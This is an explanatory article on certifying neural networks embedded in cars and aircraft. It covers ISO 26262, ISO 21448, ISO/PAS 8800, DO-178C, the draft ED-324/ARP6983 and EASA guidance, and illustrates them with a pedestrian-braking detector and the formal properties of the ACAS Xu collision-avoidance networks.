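# Certifying the safety of neural networks embedded in vehicles and aircraft

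## What is being certified, and what a certificate claims

Safety certification is a formal decision, by an authority or a body acting for one, that there is enough evidence of a machine's safety. Engineers and regulators have long experience certifying brakes, engines and conventional software, but much less certifying neural networks. Cars now use these networks to find pedestrians in camera images, and aircraft makers are developing them to find runways. An error in either task can kill people, and no engineer wrote the rules the network follows.

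### The machine and the network inside it

A cyber-physical system is a machine, such as a car or an aircraft, in which software senses and acts on the physical world. *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by a group that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) convened, adds that the machine's functions are time-sensitive. For example, an otherwise correct brake command is wrong if it arrives a second late. The machine's actions also change what its sensors measure next, so sensing, computing and acting form a closed loop.

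Networks do three jobs in this loop. Perception turns sensor readings into a description of the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead". Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be two seconds from now. Control picks the action, such as a steering angle, a brake pressure or a rate of climb. *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran and Xiang, 2020) mentions a network that does the work of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. Researchers have since used that network as a benchmark for their proof methods. One machine may use networks for all three jobs, or for just one, with ordinary code for the rest.

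An embedded neural network runs on a computer built into the vehicle or aircraft. A car cannot send each image to a data centre and wait for the answer, because the radio link may be slow or drop out. But the car's computer has much less memory and computing power than the machines used to train networks. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a survey from Airbus and the University of Toulouse, lists these hardware limits among the problems of certification. The program has to behave predictably within them, and engineers sometimes have to change the network's structure to make it fit.

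A neural network is a very long arithmetic formula, and its building block is simple. Each unit, or neuron, takes some numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$, multiplies each by a weight $w_j$, adds a constant $\theta$ called the bias, and puts the sum through an activation function $f$:

$$y = f\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j x_j + \theta\Big)$$

Much of the work on verifying networks concerns one activation function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $f(x) = \max(0, x)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a unit has inputs of 0.5 and 0.2, weights of 2 and −3, and a bias of −0.1, the weighted sum plus the bias is 0.3, and so is the output. If the second input rises to 0.4, the total drops to −0.3, so the output is 0. Units form layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. The first layer might receive the pixels of an image, and the last might produce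 a score for "pedestrian".

A training program sets the network's weights by repeatedly running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Vidot and colleagues limit their survey to networks whose training ends before installation, so the weights in the aircraft never change. The same assumption holds for the detector described below. Even when the weights are fixed, no particular weight implements a requirement such as "ignore traffic cones", so an auditor can't trace the requirement to a weight as they could trace it to a line of ordinary code.

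### A pedestrian detector

Suppose a manufacturer wants to sell a car with automatic emergency braking for pedestrians, meant for town streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. A forward camera delivers 30 frames a second. A network scores each frame for the presence of a pedestrian, and other software combines the score with radar measurements and applies the brakes. At 50 km/h the car travels about 46 centimetres between frames, and the network has 33 milliseconds to score each one.

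The manufacturer trains the network in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, then compresses it to 8-bit integers for the car's computer. An 8-bit integer can take only 256 values, so the compression rounds every weight. It also reduces the storage needed for seven million weights from 28 megabytes to 7. The manufacturer now has two networks, the trained model that the engineers studied and the deployed network, which is the compiled and compressed program that runs in the car.

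Automatic emergency braking is a legal requirement in much of the world, or soon will be. According to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026), the European Union has required emergency braking that detects pedestrians and cyclists in all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026. In the United States, a National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) rule requires the system to activate at up to 90 miles an hour. On 24 November 2026, the agency proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 because, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, model year 2025 cars did not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. The agency also wants data on unnecessary braking.

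Manufacturers rarely publish the evidence behind such systems. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published theirs for SMIRK, a braking system that exists only in a simulator and that they warn nobody should ever put in a real car. Its top requirement is that the system shall start emergency braking if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Radar finds an object ahead, and software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and object keep their present motion. If that time is less than four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to the network, whose only task is to classify the object as a pedestrian or not. If the network classifies it as a pedestrian, further software checks that the image resembles the training data and that the detection is physically plausible. If both checks pass, the car brakes at full power.

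Each half of "if and only if" addresses a different hazard. The network may miss a pedestrian, who may then die, although an attentive driver can still brake. It may also report a pedestrian where there is only a traffic cone, which leads to what engineers call ghost braking. Borg and colleagues judged that this too can be fatal and that the driver has no chance to counteract it. Lowering the threshold for reporting a pedestrian reduces misses but causes more false detections.

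The numerical targets are set per image. Within 50 metres the network may miss up to 7% of pedestrians, and within 80 metres it may produce at most one false detection per thousand images. The target for misses can be this loose because SMIRK processes at least ten images a second, so a single miss delays detection by at most a tenth of a second. A run of misses could be fatal, so another target requires that in 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the network misses a pedestrian in at most one image.

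All of this holds only in SMIRK's operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is meant to work. These are rural single-lane roads in clear daylight, at no more than 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

### Checks, and the decision that follows them

Testing means running the detector on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the right answers. To produce images for training and testing, Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, varying the walking speed in steps of one metre per second and the crossing angle in steps of 20 degrees. They trained the network on three of the simulator's human figures and used three others, including a child and a construction worker, in the final tests. Even this careful sampling omits speeds between the steps, such as two and a half metres per second.

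Verification is the check that a system meets its written requirements. Testing is one way to do this, and formal verification is another. Formal verification is a mathematical proof, usually produced by a program, that a model of the system meets a specification for every input in a stated set. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the two methods. Testing gives no formal guarantee. Formal verification gives one, but it copes badly with large systems and often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning, such as "there is a pedestrian in this image", because these typically have no mathematical form.

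Validation checks whether the requirements were the right ones. Borg and colleagues explain that under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise in a car even though nothing in it has broken, verification deals with the hazardous scenarios engineers already know, and validation searches for those they don't. SMIRK's requirements cover upright people, so a detector could pass verification against them perfectly and still never react to someone who has fallen in the road. Only validation could reveal that the requirements had left this case out.

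Certification is the decision that follows these checks. Standards bodies such as ISO, or RTCA and EUROCAE for aircraft software, publish standards on the evidence a developer should have. The evidence should be more rigorous for components whose failure could do more harm (those with a higher "integrity level"). These bodies do not approve products; in Europe, national approval authorities do. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), an authority issues a type-approval certificate for a type, or design, of vehicle, system or component. A technical service, which is a test house designated by the authority, carries out the tests and inspections. The manufacturer then issues a certificate of conformity for each car it builds, certifying that the car matches the approved type.

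The United States, by contrast, has no type approval for cars, and NHTSA does not certify them. NHTSA's *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2026) explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the federal safety standards and that the law requires them to use "reasonable care" in doing so. The manufacturer therefore produces the evidence and is the first to judge it.

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets the requirements and recognises certain industry standards as acceptable means of meeting them. Vidot and colleagues note that engineers reserve "certification" for levels above a single item of software or hardware, for which they use "qualification". Strictly, then, certification applies to a car, an aircraft or a system within one, rather than to a neural network on its own. The decision draws on evidence about the network, which usually takes the form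 of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context.

### The six claims

Vidot and colleagues summarise the European rule for aircraft systems roughly as follows: a system should safely perform its intended function under all foreseeable operating and environmental conditions. For a trained network on a small computer, this rule divides into six claims.

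1. The specification captures safe behaviour. A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. Somebody has to get from "brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent" to conditions on pixels and scores. Even the starting point is open to dispute: at the workshop behind *Science of Safe AI*, definitions of safety ran from never exceeding the speed limit to "bad things do not happen".

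2. The network meets the specification. For the detector, this is a claim about the trained 32-bit model alone: for every image in the stated set, its score is acceptable.

3. The machine containing the network is then safe. Brakes take time to act, and stopping distances depend on the road surface. Tran and Xiang draw the line between this claim and the previous one by what the specification describes. For a network on its own it describes outputs. For the whole control loop it describes the physical state of the machine, such as the distance left between the bumper and the pedestrian.

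4. The deployed network behaves as the verified one did. The 8-bit program in the car has different weights from the 32-bit model, and it runs on a different chip.

5. Operation stays within the assumed conditions. A detector for daylight goes on producing scores after dark, and the scores look no different from any others.

6. The remaining failures are rare enough. At 30 frames a second the detector processes 108,000 images in an hour of driving. An error in one image per million would therefore turn up about every nine hours, and someone has to show how seldom such errors lead to harm.

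The conclusion that the car is acceptably safe requires all six claims, and each can fail while the others hold. Suppose the car brakes when the score reaches 0.500, and the engineers have proved that the 32-bit network never scores below 0.503 on a certain set of images with a pedestrian in the car's path. Rounding the weights to 8 bits then changes some scores by as much as 0.010. The deployed network scores 0.493 on one of those images and on the next few frames, so the car does not brake. Only the fourth claim was false. The specification was right, the proof was valid, the brakes worked, the street was in full daylight, and failures of this kind may even be rare enough to meet the target.

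## What the safety standards ask for

Safety standards for cars and aircraft have two separate requirements. The first is rigorous development. The more harm a component could do, the more thoroughly its developers must specify, review and test it, so that fewer design errors survive. The second is a numerical limit on dangerous failures, such as one in a hundred million hours. ISO 26262, the main automotive standard, applies its numerical limit to hardware that breaks and relies on rigorous development to reduce human mistakes. Building software to the strictest automotive level therefore doesn't show that it fails less than once in a hundred million hours, although people often conclude that it does.

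A neural network does not fit either demand neatly, because its errors come from its design and training rather than from broken parts, yet they occur at a rate that engineers can measure, such as seven missed pedestrians in a hundred images.

### How a car component gets its integrity level

ISO 26262, published in 2011 and revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a car's electronics, whether because a part has broken or because somebody specified, designed or programmed it wrongly. Engineers start with the whole car. They list what each function could do wrong, identify the situations in which that would be dangerous, and rate each combination of malfunction and situation on three scales.

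| Scale | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity (S) | Light or moderate injury | Severe injury, survival probable | Life-threatening or fatal injury | – |
| Exposure (E) | Very rare situation | Under 1% of driving time | 1% to 10% | Over 10% |
| Controllability (C) | At least 99% of drivers can avoid the harm | At least 90% can | Fewer than 90% can | – |

Each scale also has a class 0, for example for events that injure nobody, and a hazard in class 0 on any scale needs no integrity level. For all other combinations, the standard has a table of automotive safety integrity levels (ASILs) that is equivalent to adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, meaning the manufacturer's ordinary quality processes are enough.

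Borg and colleagues judged that ghost braking in the town car described earlier can kill when another vehicle is close behind, and that the driver cannot counteract it. This corresponds to S3 and C3. If the car spends more than a tenth of its driving time with a vehicle close behind, the exposure class is E4. The total is then 10, so the requirement not to brake without reason gets ASIL D. An engineer who argues that rear-end collisions at 50 km/h are rarely life-threatening would choose S2 and arrive at ASIL C.

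A missed pedestrian may get a lower level. The injury is again S3, but a pedestrian steps into the car's path during far less than 1% of driving time (E2), and most attentive drivers would brake without help (say, C2). The total is 7, or ASIL A. The rating is low because the driver is the main safeguard. In a driverless car nobody else can brake, so controllability becomes C3. Exposure also rises, because the car relies on the detector whenever anyone is near its path. The same network could then need ASIL D for this hazard too.

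A component inherits the strictest level assigned to any hazard it can cause, unless engineers split the requirement between independent components. The detector can cause both hazards, so it starts at ASIL D.

The level then determines which methods developers should use. ISO 26262 lists methods for designing, reviewing and testing software, and rates each one as highly recommended, recommended or neither for each ASIL. Developers who replace a listed method with another have to justify the choice. The standard recommends formal verification for software at ASIL C and D, and makes no recommendation for or against it at A and B.

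### What the figure of one in a hundred million hours covers

ISO 26262 suggests a limit of $10^{-8}$ per hour at ASIL D for hazards caused by random hardware faults, or about one in 11,400 years of continuous operation. The limit for ASIL B and C is $10^{-7}$ per hour. Manufacturers may also derive a target from field data on similar, trusted designs.

Engineers can estimate these rates because hardware failures are statistically regular. For example, a particle can flip a bit in memory, or a solder joint can crack with age. Handbooks and repair records give a rate for each kind of part, and engineers add the rates up. Suppose the faults in the detector's chip that could cause ghost braking have a total rate of 500 per billion hours, and built-in checks catch 99% of them in time. The remaining rate is five per billion hours, half the ASIL D limit of ten.

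This kind of sum doesn't work for software, because a programming error is present in every copy from the day of release and causes a failure whenever the input that triggers it arrives. How often that happens depends on roads and weather as much as on the code. ISO 26262 classes these errors as systematic and counters them with rigour instead of a numerical limit. A trained network's errors are also systematic. A chip could stay far below the $10^{-8}$ limit and, with no hardware fault, still calculate a score of 0.1 for a pedestrian in plain view.

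### The aviation counterpart

Aviation standards also separate the same two requirements, but with different numbers. European and American guidance for large aeroplanes classifies failure conditions by their effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. The class also determines the development assurance level (DAL), the aviation equivalent of an ASIL. The requirements in DO-178C, the 2011 standard for airborne software, depend on the DAL.

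| Failure condition | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | DAL | Objectives in DO-178C | Code coverage in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | $10^{-9}$ | A | 71 | Statements, decisions, and each condition within a decision |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | $10^{-7}$ | B | 69 | Statements and decisions |
| Major | Significantly reduced safety margins or higher crew workload | $10^{-5}$ | C | 62 | Statements |
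| Minor | Slightly reduced safety margins | $10^{-3}$ | D | 26 | None |
| No safety effect | – | None | E | 0 | None |

Regulators derived the limit of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour from the historical accident rate. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, so they allowed $10^{-7}$ serious accidents per hour from all system failures together. They then assumed, admittedly arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions, and divided this allowance equally among them.

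The limit applies to a failure condition, such as the loss of all pitch control, and engineers calculate its probability from hardware failure rates. They include no failure rate for the software and rely on rigorous development instead. DO-178C states that meeting a DAL does not give software a failure rate. Nobody could measure one at this level anyway, since $10^{-9}$ per hour means one event in 114,000 years of flight.

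Much of that rigour consists of traceability. Developers turn the requirements for the aircraft system into high-level software requirements, refine these into low-level ones, and write code for each. Reviewers then check that every requirement has been implemented and that all code traces back to a requirement, since code that doesn't may do something nobody intended.

Structural coverage then measures how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose the braking software contains the decision "brake if the time to collision is under four seconds and the object is a pedestrian". One test in which the car brakes covers the statement that applies the brakes. Covering the decision also requires a test in which the car does not brake. At DAL A, tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For this decision, that requires three tests: both conditions true, only the time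 condition true, and only the pedestrian condition true. If tests derived from the requirements don't run some of the code, either a test or a requirement is missing, or the code has no purpose.

### Where a trained network fails these demands

Requirements are the first difficulty. A manufacturer can write a high-level requirement for the detector, as Borg and colleagues did, but nobody knows how to refine it into low-level requirements that describe a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so training images take the place of those low-level requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour emerges from the training, whereas conventional engineers would have written it down in "shall" statements.

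Traceability then fails in both directions. Engineers cannot trace a requirement to a single weight, or use the requirements to explain why one weight among seven million has the value 0.083. A reviewer of ordinary code who finds a line that no requirement calls for can ask the programmer to delete it, but a reviewer of a network has no accepted way to find the weights behind an unintended behaviour, let alone delete them safely.

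Structural coverage is easy to achieve for a neural network, and nearly worthless. The program that runs the network consists mostly of a few loops that multiply, add and apply the activation function, so one image executes every line. It usually also covers both outcomes of the comparison inside the ReLU, because some units produce positive sums and others negative ones. Bezzecchi and colleagues conclude that a single test case can give 100% coverage. But the network's behaviour depends on which units are active together, and a single test tries only one combination. A network with only 100 ReLU units has up to $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$.

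A failed test means something different for a neural network than for conventional software. When conventional software fails a test derived from a requirement, it contains an error, and the programmer corrects it. A network that misses a pedestrian in one test image may still meet its requirement if, like SMIRK's, the requirement tolerates some misses. If engineers retrain the network to detect that pedestrian, all its weights may change, and it may miss another pedestrian it used to detect.

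Some requirements for ordinary software apply easily to neural networks. The program that multiplies weights by inputs is ordinary code, and developers can trace its lines to a written description of the network's arithmetic. The chip is ordinary hardware with ordinary fault rates. Developers can also record which images and which training run produced the weights in a particular car. An auditor can therefore establish that the computer runs the intended network correctly, but this traditional evidence gives little indication of whether the network itself is any good.

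SAE International, a standards body for vehicle and aerospace engineers, runs a joint committee on machine learning with EUROCAE. The committee's statement of concerns, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), outlined what a new standard would need. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee found that traditional methods could not provide enough confidence on their own.

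### Harm without a malfunction: ISO 21448

A detector can fail to recognise a pedestrian against a low sun even when the camera and chip work and the program does what its developers designed it to do. Such a failure may involve no fault as ISO 26262 defines the term. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), whether the weakness is in the car's performance or its specification.

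Engineers working to ISO 21448 look for weaknesses in the function and the conditions that trigger them, such as low sun, a wet lens or an unusual posture. They improve the function or restrict where the car may use it, then test again. They also look for conditions that nobody has thought of, for instance by driving in varied traffic. The standard assigns no ASIL to these hazards. Instead, the manufacturer sets an acceptance criterion for the remaining risk, then a validation target, such as a distance to drive without ghost braking, and has to justify both.

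ISO 21448 covers pedestrian braking, because its scope includes emergency intervention systems and automated driving at every level from driver assistance upwards. The standard is for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, so it does not cover other AI functions in cars, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve its performance.

### ISO/PAS 8800: a framework for AI in cars

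ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, includes that engine controller as an example. ISO can publish a PAS, or "publicly available specification", with less consensus than a full international standard needs. This one applies to safety-related AI in series-production road vehicles, except mopeds. According to its scope statement, it deals mainly with machine learning but does not go into the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

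ISO/PAS 8800 extends the two older standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, to AI systems. Developers follow adapted clauses of ISO 26262 for malfunctions and an extended version of the ISO 21448 approach for inadequate performance. The extended approach includes a causal model that links an unsafe output to its sources in the data, training or design. Developers still use the older standards for hazard analysis of the whole car, so they derive the braking function's ASIL from severity, exposure and controllability.

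The developer has to turn requirements for the car into safety requirements for the AI system. This involves defining the inputs more precisely, limiting how often unsafe outputs may occur, and choosing metrics and thresholds. SMIRK's limit on consecutive misses is a requirement of this kind, though it predates the document.

Data has its own life cycle, similar to the one for software in older standards. It runs from safety analysis and requirements through design and collection to verification, validation and maintenance. For the pedestrian detector, a data requirement might be that a tenth of the images show children. Verification would mean counting those images and checking their labels. Validation would be harder, because someone has to judge whether a tenth is the right share and whether the requirements should also have covered children in wheelchairs or costumes.

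All this evidence goes into an assurance argument, which is in effect a safety case for the AI system. The document gives guidance on categories of evidence, on the roles of numerical targets and qualitative arguments, and on judging whether the whole argument holds. After sale, manufacturers collect data from cars on the road and periodically re-examine the argument. If they retrain the network, they have to validate it again before installing the new version.

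ISO/PAS 8800 has no detailed list of properties that a network must have. ISO says that applications of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for anyone to state in general what would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. This is a fair reason, but it means that two manufacturers can both follow the document and present very different evidence, one with a large test set and the other with a small test set and some proofs. The document gives an assessor a structure for comparing the two arguments but no threshold for deciding whether either is sufficient.

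ISO/PAS 8800 adopts much of the general framework of ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 report on AI and functional safety for all industries. That report classifies each application in two ways. The usage level describes the AI's role, such as making decisions inside a safety function, helping engineers develop one, or affecting safety only indirectly. The technology class describes whether existing standards are sufficient. In Class I they are. In Class II they are not, but engineers can identify other methods that provide the necessary evidence. In Class III no known set of methods provides it. The pedestrian detector makes decisions inside a safety function, and the remaining sections are largely about whether it belongs in Class II or Class III.

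TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains information but no requirements. ISO and IEC set out to replace it with TS 22440, a technical specification, which can contain requirements. They planned it in three parts, for requirements, guidance and worked examples. Much other guidance is also voluntary. For example, SAE International's *Verification and Validation of AI/ML-Based Systems in Ground Vehicles* (2026) is an information report that describes methods of checking AI components but sets no mandatory requirements.

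### ED-324/ARP6983: a draft standard with a ceiling

In aviation, a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been writing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control, since 2019. In August 2025 its members described their seventh draft to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). They planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. But in late October 2026, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence*, still listed it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026.

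The draft introduces the machine learning constituent, which is one or more trained models and the data processing needed to run them, assessed as a single unit. For a runway detector, it might include the code that crops and rescales the camera image, the network, and the code that converts the network's outputs into a position. The boundary matters because a network can depend heavily on its preprocessing. For example, changing how the image is rescaled may change the outputs even though the weights stay the same.

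Engineers traditionally draw software development as a V, down one side from requirements to code and up the other through stages of testing. The draft has two Vs, which form a W. In the first, developers specify the constituent, prepare the data, and train and verify the model. In the second, they implement that model on the aircraft's hardware and verify the result. Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025) explain in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* that an unambiguous description of the trained model connects the two Vs. Programmers implement this description, and the resulting program must preserve the properties that engineers verified in the first V. Of the documents in this section, the draft most directly addresses the fourth claim, that the deployed network behaves as the verified one did.

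The draft relies on DO-178C for software implementation and DO-254 for hardware implementation. The committee kept the traditional requirements where they still work and wrote new ones for data, training and model verification.

The draft covers only supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only models whose training ends before installation. SAE International and EUROCAE state that developers cannot use the standard for a network that the aircraft's safety analysis assigns to DAL A or B, the two levels above DAL C. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, could not yet agree on guidance for those levels.

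The ceiling excludes many of the uses in which a network would matter most. A network that points out a runway to a pilot who can already see it might qualify for DAL C or D. If the same network steers an automatic landing in fog with nothing to check it, an error could destroy the aircraft, and the standard does not apply. ISO/PAS 8800 has no comparable ceiling, so a manufacturer can apply it to an ASIL D function. However, it leaves more of the safety argument to the manufacturer than the aviation draft, which sets definite objectives for the cases it covers.

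Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has a more basic concern, which is that the draft concentrates on the development process rather than on the finished network. The FAA expects applicants to provide evidence about the deployed system. This includes how closely its outputs match the expected ones, the error to expect on new inputs, and the statistical confidence in that figure. It also includes how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, how the network behaves outside its operational design domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

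The objection has force because process evidence is convincing for conventional software only when reviewers can inspect each step from requirement to code. Training has no such steps, and a careful team with good records can still end up with bad weights. But engineers cannot rely on direct measurement alone either. They can measure an error rate of one in a thousand with a moderate number of test images, but they cannot run enough tests to show that catastrophic failures almost never happen, which is why certification relied on process in the first place. Neither approach has yet produced enough evidence by itself for DAL A, so the committee's decision to stop at DAL C looks sound.

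The FAA has agreed on how to approve one simple case. Collins Aerospace, which employs someone who co-wrote *Finding Common Ground*, proposed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed much more computation. The function is DAL D because the pilot makes the decision, so a bad recommendation would have only a minor effect. Collins submitted a description of the network and its operational design domain, the history of its training data, and test results. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of showing compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved "issue paper", a document it uses to settle novel questions case by case. The network had to meet all the normal requirements for DAL D, but these include neither structural coverage nor tracing source code to low-level requirements, so the case avoided two of the hardest problems.

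### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began with general guidance that sorts applications into levels by the role of the human. At Level 1, the AI assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts under human oversight. At Level 3, "advanced automation", it operates with little or no human intervention in real time. These levels are separate from DALs. A Level 1 assistant can still do great harm if a pilot acts on its wrong advice.

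Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2. Like the draft standard, it will not accept airborne networks at DAL A or B at first. EASA says this is because there is little operational experience with the guidance and no agreed way yet to show compliance with some of the most demanding objectives. It intends to revisit the limit as experience grows.

The concept paper also partly removes the old separation between rigour and numbers. Where the safety assessment of an aircraft system needs a probability, the developer should supply one for the network, as a conservative estimate derived from its measured performance. The estimate has to allow for the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a network's error on the data it learned from and its error on new data:

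$$E_{\text{out}} = E_{\text{in}} + \text{gap}$$

Suppose a runway detector errs on one in a thousand training images, and analysis shows that the gap is at most another one in a thousand. The assessment must then assume two errors per thousand images in operation. At one image per second, that is about seven errors an hour, whereas a major failure condition may occur at most once in 100,000 hours. Other parts of the system would have to stop almost all of these errors from affecting the aircraft. EASA notes that $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are averages, and acknowledges that relating probabilities in machine learning to safety analysis is difficult and needs further work.

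In their 2025 presentation, the members of the joint committee instead describe a deployed model as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. They treat only the supporting hardware as a source of random failures. Yet SAE International and EUROCAE also define a model's safety in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. A model can therefore be "correct" and still err on one image in a thousand, and the safety assessment has to account for such errors. EASA's approach at least makes this step explicit.

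EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a first proposal, the notice of proposed amendment NPA 2025-07. EASA describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act. The proposal covers AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, which is to adapt the general requirements to particular fields of aviation, was planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

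The part of this framework most central to a network's safety is what the agency calls AI assurance. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) described this as evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably within its declared operational domain. It includes checks on how developers selected and labelled the data, tests of robustness, and monitoring in service. Separate parts of the framework cover human oversight and explanations for users, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough on its own.

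On 3 June 2026 the agency released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper for comment until 12 August. According to EASA (2026), it adds Level 3 applications, in which the human may be remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error with rewards, and symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules. The technical scope of the guidance now extends well beyond that of the draft standard. EUROCAE's working group plans a separate report on reinforcement learning for June 2027.

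### Where formal verification stands

None of these documents requires a developer to prove anything about a network. ISO 26262 supports proof most explicitly, but it was written for conventional software. DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows a proof to replace some tests. Valot and colleagues observe that the draft ED-324 and EASA's guidance do not prescribe particular tools or methods. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, formal analysis of networks is among the emerging methods being studied as acceptable means of compliance with EASA's objectives. A manufacturer who has a proof may therefore offer it as evidence, but must persuade the assessor that the proved property matters for safety.

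| Document | Subject | What it asks for | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of car electronics | An ASIL for each hazard, development methods to match, limits on random hardware faults | Recommended for software at ASIL C and D |
| DO-178C | Airborne software | Objectives by DAL, including traceability and structural coverage | Optional, under supplement DO-333 |
| ISO 21448 | Cars that perform inadequately without a malfunction | A search for triggering conditions, and a justified criterion for the remaining risk | Optional |
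| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | AI safety requirements, a data life cycle, an assurance argument, monitoring after sale | Optional |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | AI and functional safety in all industries | Nothing binding; it offers a classification by usage and technology | Optional |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | Supervised learning in aviation, up to DAL C | Assurance of data, training and model, and preservation of the model's properties on the aircraft | Optional |
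| EASA's concept papers and NPA 2025-07 (proposed rules) | AI in aviation | AI assurance tied to the safety assessment, explainability, human oversight | Optional, under study as a means of compliance |

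## Writing down what the network must do

The first of the six claims is that the specification captures safe behaviour. A specification has a precondition, which selects a set of inputs, and a postcondition, which fixes the acceptable outputs for those inputs. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), an analysis of how ISO 26262 applies to machine learning, combines the two in one formula. For a network $F$ and inputs $x$:

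$$\forall x:\ \text{pre}(x) \Rightarrow \text{post}(x, F(x))$$

Whenever an input satisfies the precondition, the input and the network's output together must satisfy the postcondition. A verifier, the program that tries to prove this, needs both conditions stated in terms of the numbers that enter and leave the network. Engineers can write such conditions fairly easily when the inputs are distances and speeds, but it is much harder when the inputs are pixels.

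### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is the version of the ACAS X collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft whether to turn away from another aircraft, called the intruder. Its developers worked out the advice in advance and stored it in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in under 3 megabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an early verifier for such networks, lists ten properties they should have.

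Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder in feet ($\rho$), the intruder's direction relative to the aircraft's nose ($\theta$), the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own ($\psi$), and the speeds of both aircraft in feet per second. The angles are in radians. Two more quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, determine which of the 45 networks runs. The outputs are five scores, one each for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advice with the lowest score.

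Property 3 concerns an intruder coming straight at the aircraft:

$$1500 \le \rho \le 1800,\quad -0.06 \le \theta \le 0.06,\quad \psi \ge 3.10,\quad v_{\text{own}} \ge 980,\quad v_{\text{int}} \ge 960$$
$$\Rightarrow\ \text{the score for “clear of conflict” is not the lowest}$$

The intruder is about 500 metres away, within 3.4 degrees of dead ahead, and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. At these speeds the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so "clear of conflict" would be clearly wrong. The property applies to 42 of the networks, and *Reluplex* proved it for all of them. The other three cover cases where the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and at least 60 seconds remain before vertical separation is lost, so a turn may not be needed.

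Even this property covers less than its description suggests. It rules out "clear of conflict" but allows a turn in either direction. It also covers only half of the head-on encounters. Headings run from $-\pi$ to $\pi$, so an opposite heading lies at both ends of the range. An intruder with a heading of 3.12 satisfies the precondition, but one at −3.12 does not, although it is just as dangerous.

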